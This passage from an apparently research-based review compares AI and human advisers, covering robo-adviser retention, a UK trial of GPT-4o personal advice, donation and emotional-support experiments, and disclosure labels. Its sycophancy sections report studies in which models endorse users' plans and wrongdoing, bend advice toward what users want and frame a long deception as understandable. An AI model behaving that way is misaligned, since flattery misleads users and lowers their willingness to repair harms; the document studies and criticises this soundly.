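1. New clients were matched with an adviser according to who was free for a first call and who had room for more clients. The company did not consider how good the adviser was at keeping clients, so each client's adviser was close to random. Clients of different advisers were similar beforehand, apart from small differences in age, sex and how long they had been customers.
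2. For each client, the researchers calculated the share of the adviser's other clients who had stayed. Leaving out the client's own decision meant that it could not affect the adviser's score. They then divided advisers at the middle into a high-retention and a low-retention group.
3. They checked whether the client was more likely to stay if the adviser's other clients had stayed. If advisers made no difference, the two should be unrelated.

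They were related. After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of the others. The difference was largest after bad months:

| Share of clients leaving each month | After a month of gains | After a month of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Low-retention adviser | 0.45% | 0.58% |
| High-retention adviser | 0.35% | 0.35% |

The gap between the two groups of advisers more than doubled after a loss, from 0.10 to 0.23 percentage points a month. Better investments cannot explain the gap, because the algorithm chose the portfolios and clients' returns did not depend on their adviser.

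High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others, and the extra time came from meetings the advisers arranged themselves. They spent more of their time with clients when markets were calm, while low-retention advisers spent more after markets had fallen, when many clients were probably already worried. Clients who left low-retention advisers were more likely to say they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's approach, while those who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost or performance. This suggests that high-retention advisers had explained the service more convincingly, though the researchers did not assign advisers to hold more meetings.

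These advisers resemble the student coaches who succeeded by getting in touch first. Because every client had an adviser, the study shows how much the particular adviser matters, but not how many clients would have left a service with no advisers.

### What the economic model adds

A client might stay because the adviser had convinced her that the algorithm worked well, or because she liked having an adviser. Greig and colleagues built an economic model to separate these two effects. In the model, a client decides each month whether to stay or leave, based on how much more she expects to earn with the algorithm than on her own and on the service's other benefits, such as tax help or peace of mind.

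She starts with an estimate of the algorithm's advantage and updates it as results come in:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest result − old estimate) ÷ (n + 1)

Here the latest result is how much better or worse the algorithm did that month than the client's alternative, and n is her initial confidence, expressed as months of past results. Clients with high-retention advisers behaved as if they had already seen 235 months of results, or about 20 years, compared with about 140 months, or 12 years, for clients with low-retention advisers. More confident clients react less to a bad month. If the first month's result is 5 percentage points below what she expected, a client lowers her estimate by 0.02 points with a high-retention adviser and by 0.035 points with a low-retention one.

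In the model, clients gain mostly from the experience of having a good adviser, and only slightly from being more confident in the algorithm. Giving clients of low-retention advisers the same confidence as other clients would be worth 0.4% of their initial wealth. Giving them the other benefits those clients get would be worth 8.9%, and giving them both would be worth 9.6%.

The 9.6% figure is hard to believe. The average client had about $758,000 in the service, so a better adviser, who spends 18 more minutes a year with the client, would be worth about $73,000. Part of the figure comes from the assumption that the algorithm beats clients' own investing by 0.21 percentage points a month for an average of 15 years. Clients with better advisers stay longer and so earn more. If the algorithm did worse than the clients' own choices, an adviser who persuaded them to stay would cost them money.

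In the model, anything other than expected returns that makes clients stay also counts as a benefit. That could include help with taxes, but also skilled salesmanship or clients' reluctance to disappoint a friendly adviser. The company earns fees for as long as clients stay, so its interests match theirs only if the service is good for them.

The model's account of confidence has another problem. If advisers mainly gave clients confidence at the start, their effect after a loss should be greatest among new clients, who have seen few results. The paper's introduction reports this pattern, but its estimates show a somewhat larger effect among clients who had been in the service longer. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so these results do not settle whether the account is right.

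### Following an AI with no adviser

People also follow software's advice when no human adviser is involved, but usually only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could change their choices. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation, so taking more risk could raise or lower it.

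The researchers randomly assigned people to receive either an aggressive or a cautious recommendation, which different versions of GPT-4 had produced from the same information. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). For example, if one recommendation put 60% into shares and the other 20%, the groups' final holdings would differ by about 15 percentage points.

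After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Participants also tended to overrate their own choices. Of all participants, 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both higher returns and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%.

Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The figure was 41% with one and 32% without, so an explanation may help somewhat, but the experiment was too small to tell. This fits the finding from the bank that the content of advice is not the only thing that persuades people.

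The bank's customers made decisions that matched the AI's advice 68% of the time, but that figure includes customers who would have made the same choice without advice. The pension experiment's 37% captures only the difference that the advice made, so the lower figure does not mean that the employees trusted AI less. People also give too much weight to their own opinions when the adviser is human. The pension experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it shows how much influence an AI can have alone, but not whether a person would have had more.

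The advice changed how much risk people took, but it did not detectably improve their returns relative to that risk. The choice of software is therefore important, because two versions of the same product, given the same information, pushed employees towards quite different retirements. The employees did not know which version had advised them.

Another way to involve a person is to let the investor approve each trade. *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics interview, describes research by Milo Bianchi and Marie Brière on 38,000 French savers between 2016 and 2021. About 18,000 subscribed to a service that recommended portfolios and alerted them when their investments needed adjusting, but made no trades itself. Subscribers paid more attention to their savings and earned higher returns than non-subscribers, though they had chosen to join and may have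 differed in other ways.

Bianchi and Brière simulated the software making every adjustment automatically and found that returns would have been only slightly higher than when investors decided for themselves. But investors became much less likely to act on the alerts when share prices were falling. Clients of the American service were also more likely to leave after losses, unless they had a high-retention adviser. A call from an adviser during a downturn might therefore help the French savers follow the alerts, but the American results suggest it would work better if the adviser had already been in touch when markets were calm.

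### Where the debate about algorithms stands

How people respond to an algorithm depends on the decision, on whether they have seen the algorithm make mistakes and on how much control they keep. Researchers therefore no longer have good reason to expect a general dislike of algorithms or a general preference for them. In experiments that the pension researchers cite, people resisted algorithms less when they could adjust the final decision.

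Some recent studies find no aversion to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions, varying what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance with either a human adviser or one of three automated ones. The type of adviser had almost no effect on how much they trusted it or how much money they would hand over. Learning whether an investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust much more.

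These results do not necessarily contradict the bank experiment. A banker seems to relieve the worry of risking real money, and people feel little of that worry when they judge an answer or imagine an investment. The online participants in the bank study followed the advice more when a banker was involved, even though they thought an AI would be more accurate.

That reluctance may be fading as people get used to AI. The banker's effect was 15.5 points among customers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 7 points online in 2024. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show a trend. Repeating the 2021 experiment in the same branches would be a better test.

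A human adviser can also be a disadvantage. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research in which people were willing to tell a financial adviser about a medical emergency, but less willing to say they needed help because of frivolous spending, because they feared being judged. If Nadia is ashamed of her credit card debt, she might admit it to the union's programme and hide it from the pensions specialist. She might then be more inclined to follow the specialist's advice, even though it was based on the wrong figures.

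## Does following the advice leave people better off?

In a large British trial, most people who got personal advice from a chatbot said they had followed it, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than people who had chatted about their hobbies. There is little evidence on whether a human adviser would have done more. When researchers gave some people an AI adviser and others a human stranger, neither detectably changed what people decided. People rate advisers more highly for agreeing with them, even when that agreement leaves people less willing to put a mistake right.

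The bank's customers gained from following advice because it was right more often than not. The researchers could check the advice against what happened to each loan, but nobody can check in that way whether Nadia should leave her job. Researchers can only ask people later how they are doing and compare them with similar people who had a different conversation.

### Twenty minutes of advice

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each person filled in questionnaires about mood, sleep, work and health, and chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. They then chatted by text for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model widely used at the time.

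The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. One was a control group, which talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests. The other eight discussed the problem they had chosen, with a chatbot whose instructions varied in three ways:

| What varied | One version | Other version | People who later said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Minimal safety instructions | Instructions that stressed safety and drew on methods from therapy | No reliable difference |
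| Concreteness | General advice | Specific steps to take | No reliable difference |
| Personal information | None | Age and similar details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem | 73.6% without, 77.7% with |

Combining two versions of each instruction gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups of about 256 people. These groups are too small to compare one by one, but half of the roughly 2,050 participants received each version of each instruction. The researchers could therefore use the same participants for all three questions, each time comparing about 1,000 people with 1,000 others. The design can also show whether one instruction works better in combination with another, but no combination reliably changed how many people followed the advice.

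About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control group also received advice from GPT-4o, but about hobbies, so the trial had no group without advice.

People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Advice with larger or less reversible consequences was about as popular as trivial advice. The study did not vary the stakes experimentally, though, so people with serious problems may have differed in other ways.

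Luettgau and colleagues combined the questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, perhaps because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so these figures are roughly effect sizes. If so, the trial ruled out more than a tiny average benefit over talking about hobbies. Personal information raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05, but only to the level of the control group.

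People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who had not, by 0.11. However, people who followed advice about their hobbies also improved more than those who did not, by 0.17. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and start to feel better, whatever the suggestions are about.

The trial also found no group that the advice had harmed. About 6% to 8% of people in each group crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety between the two sessions. But a second model screened each message and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this screening, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

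### What the British trial leaves open

The trial relied on people's own reports, without checking whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. Someone who wants to please the researchers may claim both to have followed the advice and to feel better. Each person had only one conversation, so the results may not apply to someone who uses a chatbot every night for months, and they may not apply to someone in a crisis.

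Two to three weeks is also a short follow-up for a decision like Nadia's. Someone who had just resigned might be more anxious after three weeks but glad they did it after a year. In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, people who made an important change because of the toss were happier six months later. Most importantly for anyone choosing between software and staff, the trial had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether a friend or counsellor would have helped more.

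A chatbot with a narrower purpose has had a lasting effect. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. Among the 173 people who responded a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group, an effect size of 0.26. About three quarters of the improvement would therefore have happened anyway, and the one-month analysis was exploratory. The researchers measured distress about the one problem the chatbot addressed, and a broad well-being score like the one in the British trial could easily miss such a benefit.

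### A stranger as the adviser

A year after the British trial, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment with human advisers in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Of the 572 participants, about 150 served as advisers and the other 423 or so made the decision. The researchers randomly assigned the second group to discuss the decision by text with either ChatGPT-5.5 or a human adviser, or to decide without advice. People with an adviser first named a provisional amount, which they could change.

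| Adviser | People deciding | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 144 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | 150 | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | About 129 | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The data fit "no difference" between the two kinds of adviser about five times better than they fit a difference, which is moderately good evidence that both had the same effect. The evidence that AI advice had the same effect as no advice is weaker. People with an AI adviser gave £4.6 less on average than people with no advice, with a confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The AI could therefore have cut donations by as much as a third.

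On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the AI 5.6 for trustworthiness and 5.8 for rationality, compared with 4.4 and 4.5 for the human advisers. They also found the AI's advice more convincing and of higher quality. These gaps are about 0.9 standard deviations or more, far larger than the effects of human supporters on symptoms.

Maier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conversations. When an adviser named an amount to donate, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. But when the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it shifted its advice towards whatever the other person seemed to want. Such an adviser can be pleasant to talk to but give people little reason to change their minds.

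The human advisers were a weak comparison, though. They were other participants, strangers with no training, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI. A trained counsellor or a close friend might have had more influence. Only 64% of the people with human advisers believed they were talking to a person, although the researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception. The donation results were the same among those who did believe it.

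A donation also has no correct amount, so the experiment can show whether advice changed the decision but not whether it left anyone better off.

### When the adviser agrees too much

In the donation conversations, 87% of the AI advisers endorsed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human ones. Almost no adviser of either kind challenged the plan outright. Sycophancy is an adviser's tendency to agree with and flatter the person asking. If Nadia wrote that she planned to resign by text message on a Sunday night, a sycophantic adviser would praise her for being decisive.

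The main study of its effects is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science. They gave 11 models three kinds of text and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

- For 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often.
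- The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
- The last set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them.

The flattery can be hard to notice. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that this, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply contains no explicit approval, but it presents a long deception as a way of learning about the relationship.

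Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see how such replies affect readers. They randomly assigned participants to receive replies that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
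|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or a neutral style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as written by a person or by an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat with an AI about a real conflict from the participant's past (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again.

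In the second experiment, all the replies came from an AI, but participants who thought a person had written them rated them as better and more trustworthy. Labelling the replies as human-written made no detectable difference to how much an endorsing reply changed participants' judgement. A human adviser who agrees with everything would presumably do the same harm, so replacing software with a person helps only if the person is more willing to disagree.

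### How much of this is the comparison?

Critics have questioned the human standard Cheng and colleagues used and the replies they compared. Much of their human data came from Reddit, where, as Maier and colleagues point out, people expect to argue. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up. People might well be gentler with a friend than with an anonymous stranger.

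*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) reports that Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, made a similar point in a letter to *Science*, arguing that people also flatter one another in social life. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard is ideal, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They defended comparing AI with people who have no stake in the conflict, since many users expect AI to be neutral. They also reported similar findings when paid online workers, rather than Reddit users, judged the cases.

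The donation experiment is a fairer test of this criticism because the human advisers chatted privately with the person they advised. They endorsed the person's plan more often than not, if neutral replies are left out, but the AI did so 40 percentage points more often. The gap therefore also appears outside Reddit. Nobody has measured it against friends and relatives, who have more reason to be both kind and honest.

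The other problem is that the experiments had no neutral reply. Participants read either endorsement or criticism, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an additional study of 1,099 people that did include a neutral AI, which presented several points of view without taking sides. One conversation with a sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The study did not measure willingness to apologise, but its result suggests that the harm from flattery is smaller when measured against neutral replies than against criticism.

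Criticism may be the right comparison for advice anyway. If Nadia's plan is bad, what matters is whether she ends up better off when her adviser tells her so than when the adviser doesn't.

### Weeks of agreement

Most people who confide in a chatbot do so more than once. In a three-week study in early 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations, on topics the researchers chose because agreeing with the user could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

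The sycophantic version got the best ratings throughout. People found the conversations more helpful, felt better straight afterwards and more often said they intended to act on the advice. But their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different from that of people with the neutral or the challenging version. They spent just as much time with other people but were less satisfied with that contact, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is small (d = 0.20), and satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

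In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic version, and they tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A service that lets clients pick their own adviser should therefore expect many to pick one that agrees with them.

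### Advice that knows the person

Personal information can also make advice more persuasive, and chatbots increasingly have it because they remember earlier conversations. In the British trial, personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice by about 4 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues thought the effect might be larger in everyday use, where a chatbot may have months of conversations to draw on.

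*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports a less encouraging result. The analysis covered 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey.

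After the first conversation, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. On the first day, the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to use and differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions on how to personalise replies, so those instructions may have put people off, rather than the information it had about them. Willingness rose in all three groups during the week, and the survey group partly caught up with the ordinary chatbot's group.

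These results suggest that a chatbot can use personal information clumsily enough to lose the advantage. They do not contradict the British results, because the British researchers asked people weeks later what they had done, rather than how they felt about the advice straight after a conversation.

Many of the other changes came from repeated use, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent and useful. By the end they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that people with the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory became less comfortable asking other people, while those in the survey group did not. Every group used a chatbot, though, so the study cannot show how much of this decline in comfort would have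 happened without one.

### Ratings, following and benefit

Rating advice highly, following it and benefiting from it are separate outcomes, and each is weak evidence for the others. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to judge replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline, without knowing who had written them. The raters ranked replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. Nobody in the study followed the advice, so it cannot show whether the raters' predictions of long-term benefit were right.

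Low ratings can also go with a lasting change in what people do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a medical chatbot, which 17% of them used. Patients with access were less satisfied with their care, found it harder to communicate with their doctors and were less inclined to follow medical advice. They also had more diagnostic tests, and this increase of 1.6 percentage points persisted in the months after the experiment, while a fall in prescriptions faded. Satisfaction scores alone would suggest that the chatbot failed. The extra tests show that it changed patients' care, but not whether patients benefited, because the tests might have caught illnesses early or wasted the patients' time.

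To find out whether its programme needs a counsellor, Nadia's union could randomly offer members the software with or without one and survey them three times. It could ask after the session how useful the advice was, a month later what they had done, and a year later how their work, money and mood were. If it asked only the first question, it might well drop a counsellor who had talked members out of bad plans.

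## Does it matter whether people choose, and know, who is helping them?

People usually feel less cared for by a supportive reply when they think an AI wrote it, even if the words are identical. When researchers let people choose a listener, only those who wanted an AI clearly rated it above a person. Both findings are about how a conversation feels, which may not match changes in someone's health. In the Stockholm trial, telling clients that an AI or a therapist was writing to them made no detectable difference to their anxiety.

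If Nadia's union uses software to answer members' messages, it has to decide whether to tell members who writes the replies, and whether to let them choose who helps them or assign whoever is free.

### The same words under a different label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some of them that an AI was writing it and the others that another participant was, but an AI wrote every reply. People who thought a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic, with an effect size of 0.34. The average person in that group gave a higher rating than about 63% of the people who thought an AI had replied.

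Zhao (2025), a Stanford doctoral student, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 people in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, and found a somewhat larger effect of the label, 0.47. People rated the reply 9.2 out of 10 on average when they thought a person had written it and 8.5, which is still high, when they thought an AI had.

In Zhao's data, the label made no reliable difference to how well people thought the writer understood them, but it lowered their sense that the writer shared their feelings and cared. Software can work out that Nadia is worried about money, but she has less reason to believe that it cares about her.

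Rubin and colleagues' first study had no human-written replies, so it cannot show how good the AI's writing was. Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied both who wrote each message and who participants were told had written it, according to USC (2024). People felt more heard when an AI had written the message than when an untrained person had, and less heard when they believed it came from an AI. The human writers tended to offer practical suggestions, which may do less to make people feel heard, according to *AI can help people feel heard* (2024).

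AI writing raised ratings about as much as the AI label lowered them, so the two effects roughly cancel when replies are labeled honestly. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when the labels were accurate. People with a positive view of AI marked it down less, so the penalty might shrink as people get used to it.

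### When the label does little, or helps

The penalty for labelling advice as AI-written is smaller when people judge advice meant for someone else. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend who might be about to go through a breakup. On a five-point scale, participants rated GPT-4's advice 0.44 points higher for quality than advice written by people. Labelling a text as AI-written lowered its rating by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which was not significant under the researchers' strict test. The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers thought sounded most human, which may have made the AI label less believable.

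In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less reliable when the label credited an AI (d = 0.28) than when it credited a human alone, and adding a human to the AI label did not reduce the gap (d = 0.29). Whether a banker worked with an AI made no detectable difference to how often the German bank's customers followed the banker's advice, but following advice is a different outcome from rating its reliability.

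Believing that support comes from an AI can even make people less anxious. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work because of a traffic jam and then played them a recording of a rude supervisor. The participants wrote about the encounter to either a coworker or an AI system, and then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from an AI were less anxious afterwards than those who thought it came from a coworker (3.2 versus 3.7 on a five-point scale, d = 0.57), and less worried about what the helper thought of them.

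Because a coworker might gossip, Raveendhran and Foulk added a stranger from a support hotline to their second experiment, which had 1,099 participants. People who thought they had heard from an AI were still less anxious than the others, though by a smaller margin. Both experiments took place in 2021, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. In a third, in 2023, 448 people had real conversations about their own bad encounters, with results in the same direction.

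These results do not necessarily conflict with Rubin and colleagues' findings. People can think a human's reply is kinder and still be nervous about what that human thinks of them, especially when someone has just told them off. The people who would hide frivolous spending from a financial adviser also feared being judged. Raveendhran and Foulk measured feelings only immediately after the message, and only after minor upsets, so their results are little evidence of how people would feel over a long course of support.

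### Getting the listener one asked for

Outside experiments, people usually know whether they are talking to a person and have some say in it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between two decks of cards, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and gave them a reply from the deck they picked. In four studies, participants chose human replies more often but rated AI replies higher when they chose them.

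This design cannot show how people would rate help they had not asked for, because everyone got what they chose. People who picked the AI deck may have been those most likely to enjoy it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that assigned help regardless of preference. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned all participants to one or the other and told them which it was.

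They talked by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards people rated the conversation from 1 to 7:

| What people wanted | What they got | People | Satisfaction, compared with people who wanted and got a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 358 | 1.3 points higher |
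| AI | Human | 258 | About 0.1 points higher |
| Human | AI | 171 | 0.5 points higher |
| Human | Human | 157 | – |

People who wanted an AI and got one also found their listener more empathic, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to continue than people who talked to a human. People who wanted a human but got an AI did not differ reliably on those three measures from either group that talked to a human, and were only somewhat more satisfied than those groups.

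Shi and colleagues had a language model score the empathy in the AI's messages, and the scores were the same whether or not the person had chosen an AI. The difference therefore seems to lie in how people received the replies. People who chose an AI had expected it to be much less judgmental than a person, while people who chose a human had expected much more emotional support from a person.

This does not show that choosing improves help. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people a listener but could not randomly assign their preferences. People who like AI may rate it highly whether or not they get to choose it. To test the value of choice itself, a study would need to offer a choice to a random group of people and assign listeners to the rest without asking what they want.

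People who asked for a human and got one also rated the human no higher than people who had asked for an AI did, and they received less emotional support than they had expected. This may be because their listeners were untrained strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. A friend or a counsellor might have met their expectations.

### How one conversation affects the next choice

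After the conversation, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would want to talk to the next time something emotional happened. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers conclude that using AI for emotional support gradually leads people away from human contact.

The group sizes suggest another reading, that most of the gap comes from people who talked to a human stranger and became more willing to do so again. Among people who talked to a human, about 62% had chosen an AI beforehand and only 45.5% did so afterwards. Among those who talked to an AI, about 68% had chosen one beforehand, and the share barely changed. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so these before-and-after comparisons are rough.

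The researchers' 28-day study, carried out with OpenAI, gives clearer evidence of a shift towards AI. They randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and analysed data from 981 of them. At the start and the end, people said who they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name more than one option.

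| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Preferences hardly changed in the group that discussed non-personal topics, so daily use alone did not shift them. In the other two groups, the share who would choose an AI rose by about 10 points. The share who would choose a human fell reliably only in the personal group, where nearly three quarters would still choose one. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to end up preferring AI, although people already drawn to AI may also have prompted such replies.

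The researchers analysed fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others dropped out or missed tasks. People who dislike confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group, which would make the shift look larger than it was. Such dropout might also explain why the three groups differed so much at the start. The analysis adjusts for initial preferences but cannot adjust for the views of people who left.

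These experiments measured how people rated a conversation and whom they said they would choose, not their health. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track whom people actually turned to.

### Should a service say who is helping?

One argument for telling people who is helping them is that their beliefs about the helper affect how they respond to the help. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 84 clinical psychology students rated therapy excerpts. They preferred the AI's excerpts when they did not know the source, and the human therapist's when they did. Gagan Jain, one of the researchers, concluded that services should treat transparency and expectations as part of the intervention. If a service lets clients think a person is writing, some of the comfort they feel depends on a false belief.

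Hiding the AI could also make people trust human staff less. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected an AI had helped with a reply labelled as human thought it less empathic and supportive. A union member who discovers that "Anna from the advice team" is software may start to doubt messages from real staff.

People also learn something when they know that a person has made an effort for them. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that empathy between people builds relationships they can draw on later. Someone who mistakes software for a person may expect later support that nobody has offered.

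The main counterargument is that an honest label may keep people away from help that works. The research institute Harvard D3 warns that transparency about AI may reduce engagement and quality scores. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* compares dislike of AI with negative views of psychologists. Those views keep some people from therapy that would help them, but they don't make therapy less valuable. Similarly, disliking AI is not evidence that its help is worthless.

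The comparison does not justify hiding the source, though. If people distrusted psychologists, a clinic would explain what therapy does and how often it works, not pretend that the psychologist was someone else. A service can do the same for its software.

Nobody knows how many people a label would deter, because participants in the label experiments read the reply whichever label it had. The evidence on whether people choose a human or an AI is mixed. Wenger and colleagues' participants usually chose human replies, and Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait much longer for a person, as Festor and colleagues note. But most of Shi and colleagues' participants preferred an AI to a stranger, and in the diabetes trial more people started the programme with an app than with a coach. An "AI" label may encourage someone who is ashamed of a problem to try the service.

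A label does not protect people from bad advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings changed what people thought of a chatbot that took their side, but not how much it influenced them. A service therefore has to check the quality of its advice even if it clearly labels the adviser.

On this evidence, Nadia's union should tell members who is writing and let them choose when it has the staff. If the counsellor has a three-week waiting list, offering software in the meantime seems reasonable even to members who asked for a person. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who asked for a human but got software were no less satisfied than people who asked for a human and got one. The humans in those experiments were untrained strangers, however, so the union should not treat the software as a substitute for the counsellor.

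### Could easy help displace other people?

Because software is available at any hour, it could gradually take the place of friends and family. One version of this worry, which Ong calls "emotional offloading," is that people who always take their problems to an AI may not develop the skills to handle them alone. Loneliness pushes people to seek company, and a chatbot that relieves it may remove that push. Ong also worries that agreeable software deprives people of the disagreement they would get from a friend.

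The evidence so far is indirect. People in the month-long study said they would be less likely to choose a human, and students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used a sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others than people who used a neutral one.

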